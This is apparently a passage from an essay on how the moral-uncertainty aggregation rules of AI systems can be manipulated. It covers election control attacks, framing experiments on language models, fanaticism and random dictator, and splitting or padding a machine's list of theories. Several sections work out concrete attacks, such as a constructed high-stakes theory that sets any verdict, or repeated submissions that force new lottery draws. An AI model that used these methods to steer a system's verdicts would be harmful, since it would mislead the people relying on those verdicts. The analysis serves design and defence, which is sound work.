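Computer scientists have studied this kind of interference in elections for decades. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, asked how much work a dishonest chairman would have to do to make a favourite candidate win. The paper was published in 1992, and Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, credit it with starting the study of control attacks.

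The chairman in their model knows every voter's full ranking and knows that everybody will vote honestly. He can add, remove or partition candidates or voters. Partitioning means splitting them into groups and holding the election in stages. Partitioning the candidates is one way to set the agenda. According to *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*, partitioning the voters only remotely resembles gerrymandering.

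Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule immune to a type of control if the chairman can never use that control to turn a loser into the sole winner, and susceptible otherwise. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a fast method always finds the chairman's opportunities, and resistant if finding them is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly.

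They compared plurality voting with Condorcet voting, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one:

| Type of control | Plurality | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Resistant | Immune |
| Removing candidates | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Partitioning candidates | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| Adding voters | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Removing voters | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Partitioning voters | Vulnerable | Resistant |

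In this comparison, the theories are the voters and the options are the candidates. My Favourite Option works like a weighted plurality vote when each theory has a single favourite.

Under plurality, each extra voter adds one vote to one candidate regardless of who else joins, so the chairman only has to count supporters. But an extra candidate takes votes from several others, and how many depends on which other candidates have entered. Under Condorcet voting, a new candidate does not change the pairwise results between existing candidates, so adding candidates can never help a loser win. Extra voters affect every pairwise contest at once, and their effects partly cancel.

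A voting rule that resists changes to its voters offers a machine little protection against changes to its theories, because resistance concerns large problems and a machine is likely to combine only a few theories. Bartholdi and colleagues give an example in which the chairman can add any of five spoilers to a plurality election, and only one combination elects his favourite. There are only 32 combinations, so a computer can try them all immediately. The researchers acknowledge that any problem with a fixed maximum size is technically easy, and that their results describe worst cases rather than typical elections.

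Julia's case is smaller still. With three theories there are seven possible lists, and with a single theory every rule obeys that theory. The other four lists give these verdicts if her remaining credences keep their proportions:

| Theories on the list | My Favourite Theory | Pairwise majority | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Convict | Retrial | Retrial |
| Utilitarian and common-sense | Convict | Convict | Retrial |
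| Utilitarian and deontological | Convict | Convict | Convict |
| Common-sense and deontological | Retrial | Retrial | Retrial |

Someone who can remove theories at will can therefore get any of the three verdicts under any of the three rules, but can get an acquittal only by removing every theory except the deontological one.

The assumption that the chairman knows how everyone will vote also becomes realistic when the voters are moral theories. Bartholdi and colleagues say that their assumptions about the chairman are not meant to be realistic, because a real chairman rarely knows this. With moral theories, the openness that protects a machine against strategic voting also gives the controller complete information.

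Condorcet voting's resistance to control also depends on the chairman having to add or remove whole voters. Someone who can adjust credences has an easier task. Finding the smallest change in credences that makes a given option win every pairwise contest is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. So under pairwise majority, a weighted list of theories is easier to control than an electorate.

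### Who can reach which input

How much manipulation is possible in practice depends on who has access to what. A deployed AI system usually has a developer, who trains it, and an operator, a business that builds a product on it and writes its standing instructions. Users then give it cases to consider. Other people supply inputs by answering surveys, labelling training examples, or writing the web pages and documents that the system reads.

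| Person | Inputs within reach | Possible interference |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The list of theories, the aggregation rule, the source of the credences, the method of scoring | Leave out the deontological theory, so that pairwise majority convicts |
| Operator | The options and their order; the credences, if the system accepts them as a setting | Offer Julia only conviction and acquittal |
| User | The description of the case and of what will happen by default | Describe the preferred outcome as already under way |
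| Survey respondent or annotator | Credences that come from surveys, and the labelled examples behind the scores | Report certainty in place of a 60% credence |
| Author of text the system reads | Facts about the case, and arguments that may alter credences | Leave out the historical importance of a photograph |

The rows for developers and annotators follow from the systems built by Ecoffet and Lehman and by Takeshita and colleagues. The other rows are inferences about what a deployed version would allow. Hackers have no row because a successful hacker gains whatever access the victim had.

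Developers can do the most, but they are few and identifiable. Each respondent has little influence, but there are many of them and they are hard to trace. How much influence a respondent has depends on the rule. Suppose Julia's credences are the average of 1,000 people's answers, and some of those people have 60% credence in common-sense morality and 40% in the utilitarian variant but claim to be certain of common-sense morality. Each exaggeration moves 0.04 of a percentage point from the second theory to the first. Only one point separates the two theories, so it takes 13 such respondents to change My Favourite Theory's verdict from conviction to a retrial.

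Under pairwise majority, 376 people, more than a third of those surveyed, would have to exaggerate by the same amount in the other direction to push the utilitarian variant past 50% and get a conviction.

### Evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence of such interference, because there are few systems to interfere with. Baum noted in 2024 that AI systems built on social choice were uncommon and used mainly for research. He saw little need to act against manipulation of those systems, and recommended watching for new developments while researchers prepared countermeasures. The AI systems people now consult on moral questions are mostly language models. According to Baum and Slavkovik, developers who align such systems with human feedback are aggregating people's preferences, often without describing it that way. This differs from applying an explicit rule to a list of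 theories with stated credences.

Researchers have tested whether a language model's moral verdict depends on how someone asks the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about these models' moral judgements do not hold.

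Other experiments vary which outcome will happen if nobody intervenes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used 13 pairs of scenarios and reported that language models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the same design on a larger scale. In one of its scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model is asked whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model is asked whether the driver should stop it. A model that favours ending the deer's suffering should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. A model that answers no to both has recommended leaving the deer alive in the first version and letting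 it be killed in the second.

To find difficult cases, they took 657 scenarios and had a language model answer each in the roles of a utilitarian, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who puts relationships and responsibility for others first) and a contractualist (who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject). They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least two of these roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then put the scenarios to eight models without assigning any role:

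| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

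The first two columns together give the figure that matters to someone who writes the descriptions, which is the share of scenarios in which changing the default reversed the model's recommended outcome. This share was 56% for Gemma 3 12B and about 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the weakest bias towards inaction, but changing the default still reversed the outcome in 29% of scenarios, mostly because the model recommended intervening both times. In each of the three families that supplied two models, the larger one was less biased towards inaction. Most of the eight models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

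The description mattered most where the moral roles disagreed. On average, the eight models recommended inaction both times in about 30% of the selected scenarios and 12% of a random sample of the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it, lowered the average rate. Asking it to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed default, raised it. The first two prompts made models more consistent overall, but models also recommended action both times more often.

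A system that refuses to act in both versions of a dilemma is not always making a mistake. A theory like the deontology in Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley case always scores doing nothing highest, so it can consistently recommend inaction in both. Lee and colleagues accordingly say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better. But a machine that gave such a theory enough credence would be just as easy to steer by changing the default, even if it followed its rule faithfully.

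In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate the causes of these shifts. He put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. He kept each story the same but varied whether the question asked the model to approve or oppose a course of action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. Separately, he had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales.

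He measured bias as the probability that a model endorses a course when "yes" expresses endorsement, minus the probability when "no" does. A model with settled views scores 0, and the extremes are −1 and +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.91, the largest bias in the study, though this estimate rests on incomplete data. Of this, −0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no reasoning, scored only −0.08 on the same test, but the neutral labels revealed a pull of +0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter stood for it. The usual check, which asks the question both ways and compares the answers, would have missed this. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias.

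The biases were largest in dilemmas where the model rated the two courses nearly equal, and they mostly vanished where it clearly preferred one. Similarly, a small change to the credences affects an aggregation rule's result most when the totals are close. When Huang let the models answer in free text and had a second model record which course they had chosen, the verdicts correlated well with the numerical ratings (median 0.87). Much of the instability therefore came from the form of the answer and could be avoided.

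These results show that a language model's answers are sensitive to their inputs, not that the model aggregates moral theories. The same would be true of a model that followed one theory carelessly or no theory at all. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the five moral roles only selected the scenarios, so the results give no reason to think that the tested models contain five theories and weigh them. If anything, sensitivity to the order of the answers is evidence against the idea that a model applies a fixed rule to stable scores, because the Borda rule, variance voting and maximising expected choiceworthiness all give the same result whichever option is listed first, except when there is a tie. The experiments also do not test whether adding an option changes the verdict, because both Lee and colleagues and Huang offered only two courses of action.

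The findings matter more directly if a designer uses a language model to supply the scores for an explicit rule, as Takeshita and colleagues did. The rule would then be combining distorted scores, even if it combined them correctly. Suppose a model endorses a course of action 90% of the time when "yes" expresses endorsement and 30% when "no" does. Someone who chose the wording could report support of either 90% or 30%. Asking both ways and averaging gives 60% and takes that choice away from whoever writes the question. But the results for GPT-5.6 Luna show that a designer would also need neutral labels to find out whether the model simply prefers to give an affirmative verdict.

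## Two rules offered as immune: a fixed common scale and a lottery

A designer can defend a machine by choosing an aggregation rule that ignores the inputs outsiders are likely to be able to influence. Two rules largely do this. One is maximising expected choiceworthiness, provided the common scale is fixed before the options are listed. The other is random dictator, which picks a theory by lottery. Each blocks several kinds of manipulation but is still vulnerable to others.

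### The case for expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness when the gaps between a theory's scores are meaningful and a point is worth the same under every theory. Their main argument is that a rule should weigh how likely a theory is against how much is at stake if it is true. If a decision is minor under the slightly more plausible of two theories but gravely important under the other, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option follow the more plausible theory, however large the difference in stakes.

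Weighing stakes also allows compromise. In one example from MacAskill and colleagues, Rebecca is evenly split between two views of a good life, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realisation. She can choose a life of decadence, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with nearly all the pleasure of the first and nearly all the self-realisation of the second. They think she should clearly take the middle path, although neither view ranks it first.

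The rule's resistance to manipulation follows from its formula. The total for an option a is

E(a) = C₁ × W₁(a) + C₂ × W₂(a) + …

where C₁ is the credence in the first theory, W₁(a) is that theory's score for a, and so on through the list. In the trolley case with five people on the track and credences of 0.55 in utilitarianism and 0.45 in deontology, the totals were −2.35 for pushing, −1.55 for switching and −2.75 for doing nothing.

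The formula for an option's total does not use any other option's scores. If someone adds a fourth option that both theories score at −100, its total is −100 and the other three totals stay the same. The rule therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Variance voting does not, because its rescaling depends on which options are on the list.

The order in which options are compared doesn't matter either, as long as every option is compared. If the machine first compares pushing with doing nothing, pushing wins, and then switching beats pushing. Any other order also ends with switching, because each option's score is fixed. In a sequence of decisions, an early question can't use up a voting budget, because there isn't one. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the weighted sum can serve as an ordinary reward in reinforcement learning, so a machine can plan for the whole sequence at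 once.

Splitting a theory has no effect if the parts have the same scores and the same total credence as the original. Suppose someone replaces utilitarianism, with credence 0.55, with two versions that have credences of 0.30 and 0.25. Together they contribute 0.30 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.55 to the score for pushing, the same as the single theory did.

All this depends on the scores being fixed in advance. Some theories may score an act by comparing it with the alternatives. If a theory gives 1 point to the best available act and 0 to every other, adding a better act takes the point away from the previous best act and so changes its total.

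### Whoever sets the scale sets the result

The formula also shows what an attacker would want to change. Ecoffet and Lehman's tenfold change of unit altered their agents' conduct by changing a single number, deontology's score for switching in the classic trolley problem, from −1 to −10. Agents that used variance voting, however, behaved the same on both scales.

The scores determine the size of the effect. With X people on the main track and a penalty of k for switching, the machine switches when its credence in utilitarianism is above k / (X − 1 + k).

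| People on the main track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch, k = 1 | Credence needed, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |

In the three-option case, someone can produce any verdict by multiplying all the deontological scores by a single number. If that number is less than about 0.41, the machine pushes the man. Between 0.41 and about 3.67 it flips the switch, and above 3.67 it does nothing.

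With two theories, multiplying one theory's scores by ten has the same effect on the decision as multiplying its credence by ten and then rescaling both credences to add up to 1. Here that would be equivalent to raising the credence in deontology from 45% to about 89%. Anyone who checked only the stored credences would still see 45%.

MacAskill and colleagues similarly argue that strength of reasons is a real property, like mass, so a theory whose scores are all k times another's is a different theory. Choosing a scale then means deciding how much credence to give each of infinitely many versions of a theory. They recommend deciding this as moral philosophers usually do, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments.

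Their example is Sophie, who used to give her family's welfare extra weight and has come to believe that everyone counts equally. She could raise strangers to the weight her family had, or lower her family to the weight strangers had. If she changed her mind because the impartial view is simpler, they think she should mostly favour the lower weight. If she did so because it seemed arbitrary who her relatives are, they think she should favour the higher one. If her family used to count ten times as much as strangers, the two versions differ by the same factor as Ecoffet and Lehman's two deontologies. Which version she adopts depends on the argument that persuaded her, so if a machine formed its scale this way, someone could influence the scale by choosing which argument to present.

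Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers could obtain a common scale from human experts, either by asking for scores or by inferring them from the experts' judgements about particular cases. The second method is harder to distort by accident, but an expert could still do it deliberately. For example, if an expert has equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology and is indifferent about switching when four people are on the main track, the inferred value of k is 3. By claiming to be indifferent at eleven people, the expert would raise it to 10.

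### Adding a theory with enormous stakes

An attacker who can add a theory does not need to alter the scale of the existing ones. A theory with 1% credence and 1,000 points at stake contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the difference between two options. One with 99% credence and 10 points at stake contributes 9.9, so the theory that is almost certainly false decides the outcome. Philosophers call this fanaticism and usually discuss it as a flaw in the rule, but an attacker can also exploit it.

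*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right room, a person has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live in the left room, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. Deontology, which here includes an absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger, scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. With 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, the totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. With these scores, it would go right at any credence in deontology above roughly 0.011%.

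Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism precisely. A group of theories is dominant if the combined ranking of the options is the one that group would give alone, and the remaining theories would have given a different one. Dominance can be reasonable, as when two theories with nearly equal credence cancel out and a third with 1% credence breaks the tie. A rule is fanatical for a given level of credence if, for any set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with no more than that much credence that would dominate.

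They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. The proof constructs the dominating theory, so it also works as instructions for an attacker:

1. Take the largest of the current totals, ignoring minus signs, and call it s.
2. Put the options in the desired order, worst first, with something other than the current winner at the top.
3. Add a theory with credence c that gives the option in position i a score of i × (2s + 1) / c.

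Weighting by credence cancels c, so the new theory adds i × (2s + 1) to each total. The amounts added to neighbouring options differ by 2s + 1. The old totals differ by at most 2s, so they cannot reverse the new theory's order.

In the three-option trolley case, s is 2.75. A theory with 0.1% credence could make the machine push the man by scoring doing nothing at 6,500, switching at 13,000 and pushing at 19,500. An attacker who cares only about which option wins could use much lower scores, with 800 points for pushing and none for the other two options. The common scale does not prevent this, because the attacker accepts it and claims a very large number of points on it.

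### Remedies for fanaticism

One response is to give such theories no credence. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested it may be irrational to give them more than infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, because zero credence means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind, and even infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when philosophers such as Kant may have held views of this kind. Their argument concerns what a person should believe, so a machine's designer can still keep a closed list of theories for practical reasons without claiming that every missing theory is certainly false.

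Infinite stakes cause a further problem. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% certain of utilitarianism and gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The total for lying is then minus infinity, even though he is almost certain that he should lie. If he also gives some credence to a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, both options total minus infinity. When an act is infinitely right on one theory and infinitely wrong on another, its total is undefined. An attacker could use two such theories to leave a machine without a verdict.

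MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that the same difficulty affects decisions under ordinary uncertainty, for example about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, and that a solution there will probably work here too. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings of the options only and giving them Borda scores. That removes the infinite stakes, but Borda scores depend on which options are on the list, so the rule loses one of its main protections.

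Their last suggestion is to question the scale. If Doug assumes that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the importance of saving a life, then lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. If he assumes instead that they agree about the wrongness of lying, then utilitarianism gives the ten lives a weight that absolutism cannot outrank. In their example, Doug should lie if his credence in this second version of utilitarianism is at least a 99th of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%. This restores the sensible verdict the same way an attacker would change a verdict, by letting a theory with a tiny credence and a suitable scale decide the outcome.

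The standard response to infinite values is to set upper and lower limits on scores. In the case with 1% credence, limits that keep every gap below 990 points would stop the minor theory from outweighing the 9.9 points on the other side. MacAskill and colleagues object that limits make decisions depend oddly on facts about the past and lead to bizarre choices near the limit.

Szabo and colleagues propose two other rules. For each option, the trimmed mean discards the theories that score it lowest, up to a total credence of k, and those that score it highest, up to the same total. It then adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. With k at 10%, the firefighting robot discards deontology and goes left. The highest median rule picks the option with the highest credence-weighted median score. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean resists fanatical theories with a total credence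 of up to k but not above it, and that the highest median resists them at any credence below 50%.

The tradeoff is less sensitivity to stakes. Under the highest median, any theory with more than 50% credence decides alone, whatever the others have at stake. In the trolley case, the machine would push the man because utilitarianism has 55% credence. Szabo and colleagues think a moderate amount of trimming is probably the best compromise.

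They do not discuss splitting, but their trimmed mean is vulnerable to it because it discards only whole theories. Suppose the robot has 85% credence in utilitarianism and 15% in a milder deontology that scores the left room −8 and the right room −1. With k at 10%, the rule discards nothing. The totals are −2.05 for the left room and −1.85 for the right, so the robot goes right. If someone lists the deontology as two identical theories with 7.5% each, the rule discards one of them for each room. The totals become −1.45 and −1.775, and the robot goes left. A version that discarded exactly 10% of credence, including parts of theories, would avoid this.

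### The case for drawing a theory by lot

Random dictator uses no scores, so it needs no common scale. Gibbard describes it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one and choosing the option ranked first on it. A false ballot cannot help the voter who casts it. It has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it can only replace the voter's favourite with another option.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that hardly any other rule has this property. He considered all procedures that take rankings without ties and give each option a probability of winning, and called one strategy-proof if no voter could get a better lottery by lying, however strongly they felt about each option. Every strategy-proof procedure is a random mixture of simpler ones, in each of which either a single voter decides or only two fixed options can win.

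Gibbard's example of the second kind draws two options at random and lets the majority choose between them. In Julia's original case, this gives a retrial a probability of 2/3 and an acquittal 1/3. It can also select an option that everyone thinks is worse than one that wasn't drawn. When there are at least three options, the only immune procedures that never do this are mixtures of dictatorships. Gibbard credits this result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

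A rule that resists false ballots can still be vulnerable to control. Suppose someone adds a fourth verdict that all of Julia's theories rank last. Under the procedure that draws two options, conviction's chance of winning rises from zero to 1 in 6, because it now wins if the draw pairs it with the new verdict.

Random dictator does not have this weakness. It uses only each theory's first choice, so adding an option that no theory ranks first does not change the probabilities of Julia's three verdicts. If a new option does become a theory's favourite, it takes probability only from that theory's previous favourite. Splitting the deontological theory into two parts with 16% and 15% leaves the probability of acquittal at 31%.

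Small changes in credence also have small effects under random dictator. In the survey example, 13 people who exaggerated their credence could change My Favourite Theory's verdict from conviction to a retrial, but under random dictator they would shift the probabilities by only about half a percentage point.

Gibbard's proof assumes that nobody is indifferent between options, but moral theories often are, since many permit several acts and rank none of them above the others. One extension draws a second theory to choose among the first theory's favourites, then a third if ties remain. This is still strategy-proof and never picks an option that is worse than another according to some theory and better according to none. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension is both strategy-proof and efficient by a stricter standard that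 compares whole lotteries. If a designer instead breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, whoever orders the list has some control over the result.

### Ignored compromises and the doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman make two objections to lotteries. The first is that random dictator never chooses a compromise:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
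| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Action B almost entirely satisfies both theories, but neither ranks it first, so the lottery never picks it. With equal credences, each theory's expected score from the lottery is 50, whereas B would give each a certain 99. B scores better than the lottery on both theories whenever each has a credence between 1% and 99%.

Gibbard's second corollary shows that this drawback is not specific to one rule. With at least three options, the only strategy-proof procedure that never chooses a lottery when another lottery is better for everyone is a plain dictatorship. The proof uses a compromise like action B, which every voter prefers to the lottery. Gibbard called the strategy-proof mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to make decisions.

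The second objection to the lottery is the doomsday button example. Two theories, with 39.9% and 60% credence, score pressing the button at −1,000 and −10,000. A third theory, with 0.1% credence, favours pressing it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest imagining that the button shuts down the internet forever and that the third theory opposes all technology. A single draw has a 0.1% chance of leading the machine to press the button. If the machine draws again for every decision and the button is always available, the chance that it has pressed the button after n decisions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 50% after 693 decisions and 63% after 1,000. A machine that made one decision a minute would reach 1,000 in less than 17 hours.

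A system that maximises expected choiceworthiness would press the button only if the third theory rated pressing it about 6.5 million points above the best alternative, whereas under random dictator the theory only has to rank pressing it first.

Other lotteries do not remove the danger. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a method that allows compromise by relaxing Gibbard's conditions, but they argue that any lottery that gives theories influence in proportion to credence must give the button some chance. Newberry and Ord avoid the problem in their moral parliament because the delegates believe there will be a lottery, but none is held.

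One solution is to draw a theory once, before deployment, and have the machine always follow it. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, because many teams might deploy many machines, each with its own draw, and every update to the credences would seem to require another. With 1,000 independent draws, the chance that at least one machine ends up following the third theory is again 63%.

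Repeated draws also help an ordinary user. Someone who wants Julia to acquit has a 31% chance on the first attempt. If a machine in her position draws again each time the user submits the case, the chance of at least one acquittal in three attempts is 67%. Storing the first answer prevents this only if the system recognises a reworded case as the same one.

A designer might exclude theories below some minimum credence before each draw. That would disable the doomsday button, but it would make splitting effective again. With a minimum of 1%, a theory with 1.5% credence would drop out of the draw if it were listed as two equal halves.

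### What remains within reach

| What the attacker does | Expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Splits a theory without changing its total credence | No effect | No effect |
| Adds an option that no theory ranks first | Existing options keep their order, but a compromise can win | No effect |
| Removes the leading option | The runner-up wins | Its probability passes to its supporters' next choices |
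| Multiplies one theory's scores by ten | Can reverse the decision | No effect |
| Adds a theory with 0.1% credence | Can produce any verdict | Gains a 0.1% chance per draw |
| Gets the machine to decide again | Same answer | New draw |

Neither rule protects against someone who can delete options. If a clerk removes the retrial from Julia's list, random dictator gives acquittal a 65% chance instead of 31%, because common-sense morality ranks acquittal second, behind the retrial.

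The two rules need different safeguards. A designer who uses a fixed scale can publish and lock it before any cases arrive, because the scale doesn't need to change between cases. But every new theory must be scored on that scale, so adding one gives someone another chance to manipulate the result. A designer who uses a lottery has to protect the source of random numbers and decide who may trigger a new draw. Someone who can predict the next number can wait to submit a case until the theory they want is about to come up.

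## Adding copies of a theory

Someone who can edit the list of theories can exploit copies in two ways. They can split a theory into identical copies whose credences add up to the original's, or pad the list with copies that carry extra credence. Splitting changes the result under some rules, but not under expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale or random dictator. A designer can therefore defeat splitting by choosing a suitable rule, but has to deal with padding earlier, when setting the credences.

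Splitting a theory may not look like tampering. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that most ethical theories have countless variants, and someone may always discover that what seemed to be one theory is really two that disagree in an unusual case.

### Splitting under My Favourite Theory

Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people ought to do whatever is best for themselves. If this person finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible, each version has a credence of 9%, so under My Favourite Theory the person should follow egoism. They may then have to do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

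Splitting a theory therefore harms it, so an attacker would split a rival of the theory they favor. A theory with credence C falls behind one with credence R if it is split into more than C/R equal parts. In the example, the theory would tie with egoism if split into nine parts and lose to it if split into ten.

When the credences are close, splitting one or two theories can change the verdict. The judge Julia has 35% credence in the utilitarian variant, 34% in common-sense morality and 31% in deontology, so she convicts under My Favourite Theory. Splitting the utilitarian variant into two equal versions gives each 17.5%, which puts common-sense morality ahead and leads to a retrial. Splitting common-sense morality in the same way puts deontology ahead, and Julia acquits, even though no credence has moved from one camp to another.

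### Why most rules add the parts back together

Splitting a theory's credence among copies has no effect on expected choiceworthiness, because the copies together add as much to each total as the original theory did. The same is true of any rule that multiplies each theory's credence by a number and adds up the results, if the number depends only on what the theory implies about the option and its rivals. Under the Borda rule, this number is the points the theory gives the option. Under My Favourite Option, it is 1 if the theory permits the option and 0 if not. Pairwise majorities are also found by adding up credences, so splitting doesn't affect them either. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the copies' credences are exponents on the same quantity, and they add up to the original exponent.

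The result depends on the copies agreeing in whatever the rule measures. For expected choiceworthiness, they need the same scores, not just the same ranking. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses amplified variants of a theory, which keep its structure but multiply all the differences in score between options by a constant. He argues that the usual arguments for a moral theory give no reason to prefer one amplitude to another, so any division of credence between these variants is arbitrary.

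In the trolley case, the machine has credences of 0.55 in utilitarianism and 0.45 in deontology. Suppose an attacker splits deontology into two copies, each with half its credence, and multiplies one copy's scores by ten. This has the same effect as multiplying all of deontology's scores by 5.5, which is enough to make the machine do nothing instead of flipping the switch.

Variance voting cancels the amplification because it rescales each copy separately, but it has a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman compute the variance as an average over all the situations the machine encounters. Suppose half of deontology's credence goes to a version that agrees with the original about trolleys but judges some other situation much more harshly, doubling its standard deviation. Its votes on the trolley are then half as strong, and deontology as a whole loses a quarter of its influence there.

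Splitting a theory into copies gains it nothing in a moral parliament if the number of delegates matches the credences exactly. Newberry and Ord note that it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten versions of it have nine each, because delegates vote as individuals. They add that a parliament of 100 has trouble representing fractions of a percent, and suggest enlarging it. If a designer instead started from 100 seats and rounded each theory to the nearest whole delegate, splitting a theory could gain it delegates. A deontology with 40% credence, listed as 64 versions with 0.625% each, would get 64 delegates, while utilitarianism with 60% would get 60.

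### Splitting under quadratic voting

Under Nash voting, each theory has an agent that spends a limited budget on votes. The designer can give every agent the same budget and multiply its votes by the credence in its theory, or make each budget proportional to that credence and count the votes as they are. Ecoffet and Lehman show that the second design is sensitive to splitting when the cost of a vote is its square.

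In their example, deontology has 40% credence and utilitarianism 60%, and the machine makes a single choice between doing nothing and flipping a switch. The deontological agent has a budget of 0.4, so it can cast √0.4 votes, or about 0.63, for doing nothing. The utilitarian agent can cast √0.6, about 0.77, for flipping the switch, and wins with 55% of the votes. The designer then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and gives each 20%. Both still favour doing nothing, and together they can cast 2√0.2 votes, about 0.89, so doing nothing wins with 54%.

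The general result takes one line. If n equal parts share a credence of C, each has a budget of C/n and casts a vote of √(C/n), so the total is

n × √(C/n) = √(nC).

Splitting a theory into n versions multiplies its total votes by √n. A minority theory with credence C therefore outvotes a single rival with credence R once n is greater than R/C. A theory with 10% credence needs ten versions to outvote one with 90%. With the same credences, an attacker also needs ten versions under My Favourite Theory, but has to split the majority theory instead. A theory with 0.1% credence would need 1,000 versions to outvote one with 99.9%. If both theories are split, the one with the larger product of credence and number of versions wins.

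Splitting a theory into equal parts gains votes when the cost of a vote rises faster than its size. If a vote of size v costs v^p, then n equal parts sharing a budget of C cast a total of n^(1 − 1/p) × C^(1/p). When p is 1, the total is C for any n, so splitting gains nothing. As p increases, the total approaches n, so the system ends up counting the entries on its list of theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman chose equal budgets with credence-weighted votes for this reason. A full-sized vote from each form of deontology then has a weight of 0.2, and together they have the same 0.4 as before. The protection also holds over a series of decisions, although they don't show this. A single agent with the copies' combined credence could match the result of any votes they cast by casting the weighted average of those votes. If the cost of a vote is linear or squared, that average never costs more than the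 copies spend on average, so the copies can't achieve anything that the original could not.

| Rule | Effect of splitting a theory at constant total credence |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Weakens it |
| My Favourite Option, Borda rule, pairwise majority, random dictator | None if the copies rank the options alike |
| Expected choiceworthiness | None if the copies have the same scores |
| Variance voting | None if the copies also have the same variance |
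| Nash voting with equal budgets | None |
| Nash voting with budgets proportional to credence and squared costs | Strengthens it |
| Moral parliament | None unless the designer rounds the number of delegates |
| Nash bargaining solution | None if the disagreement point stays the same |
| Trimmed mean that discards whole theories | Can change the result |

### Copies that bring new credence

Adding copies works best when the designer gives every listed theory the same weight, as Takeshita and colleagues did in their experiments with three language models. With two theories, each has 50% of the weight. If someone adds two copies of one, it fills three of the four entries and has 75%. In general, adding k copies of one theory to a list of m theories gives that theory a share of (1 + k)/(m + k), which is a majority when k is at least m − 1.

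In the trolley case with equal credences, the switch has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at −1.5 against −2.5 for each alternative. Adding two copies of either theory raises its share of the credence to 75%, and the option it ranks highest then ties with the switch. A third added copy breaks the tie, and the machine pushes the man or does nothing, depending on which theory someone has copied.

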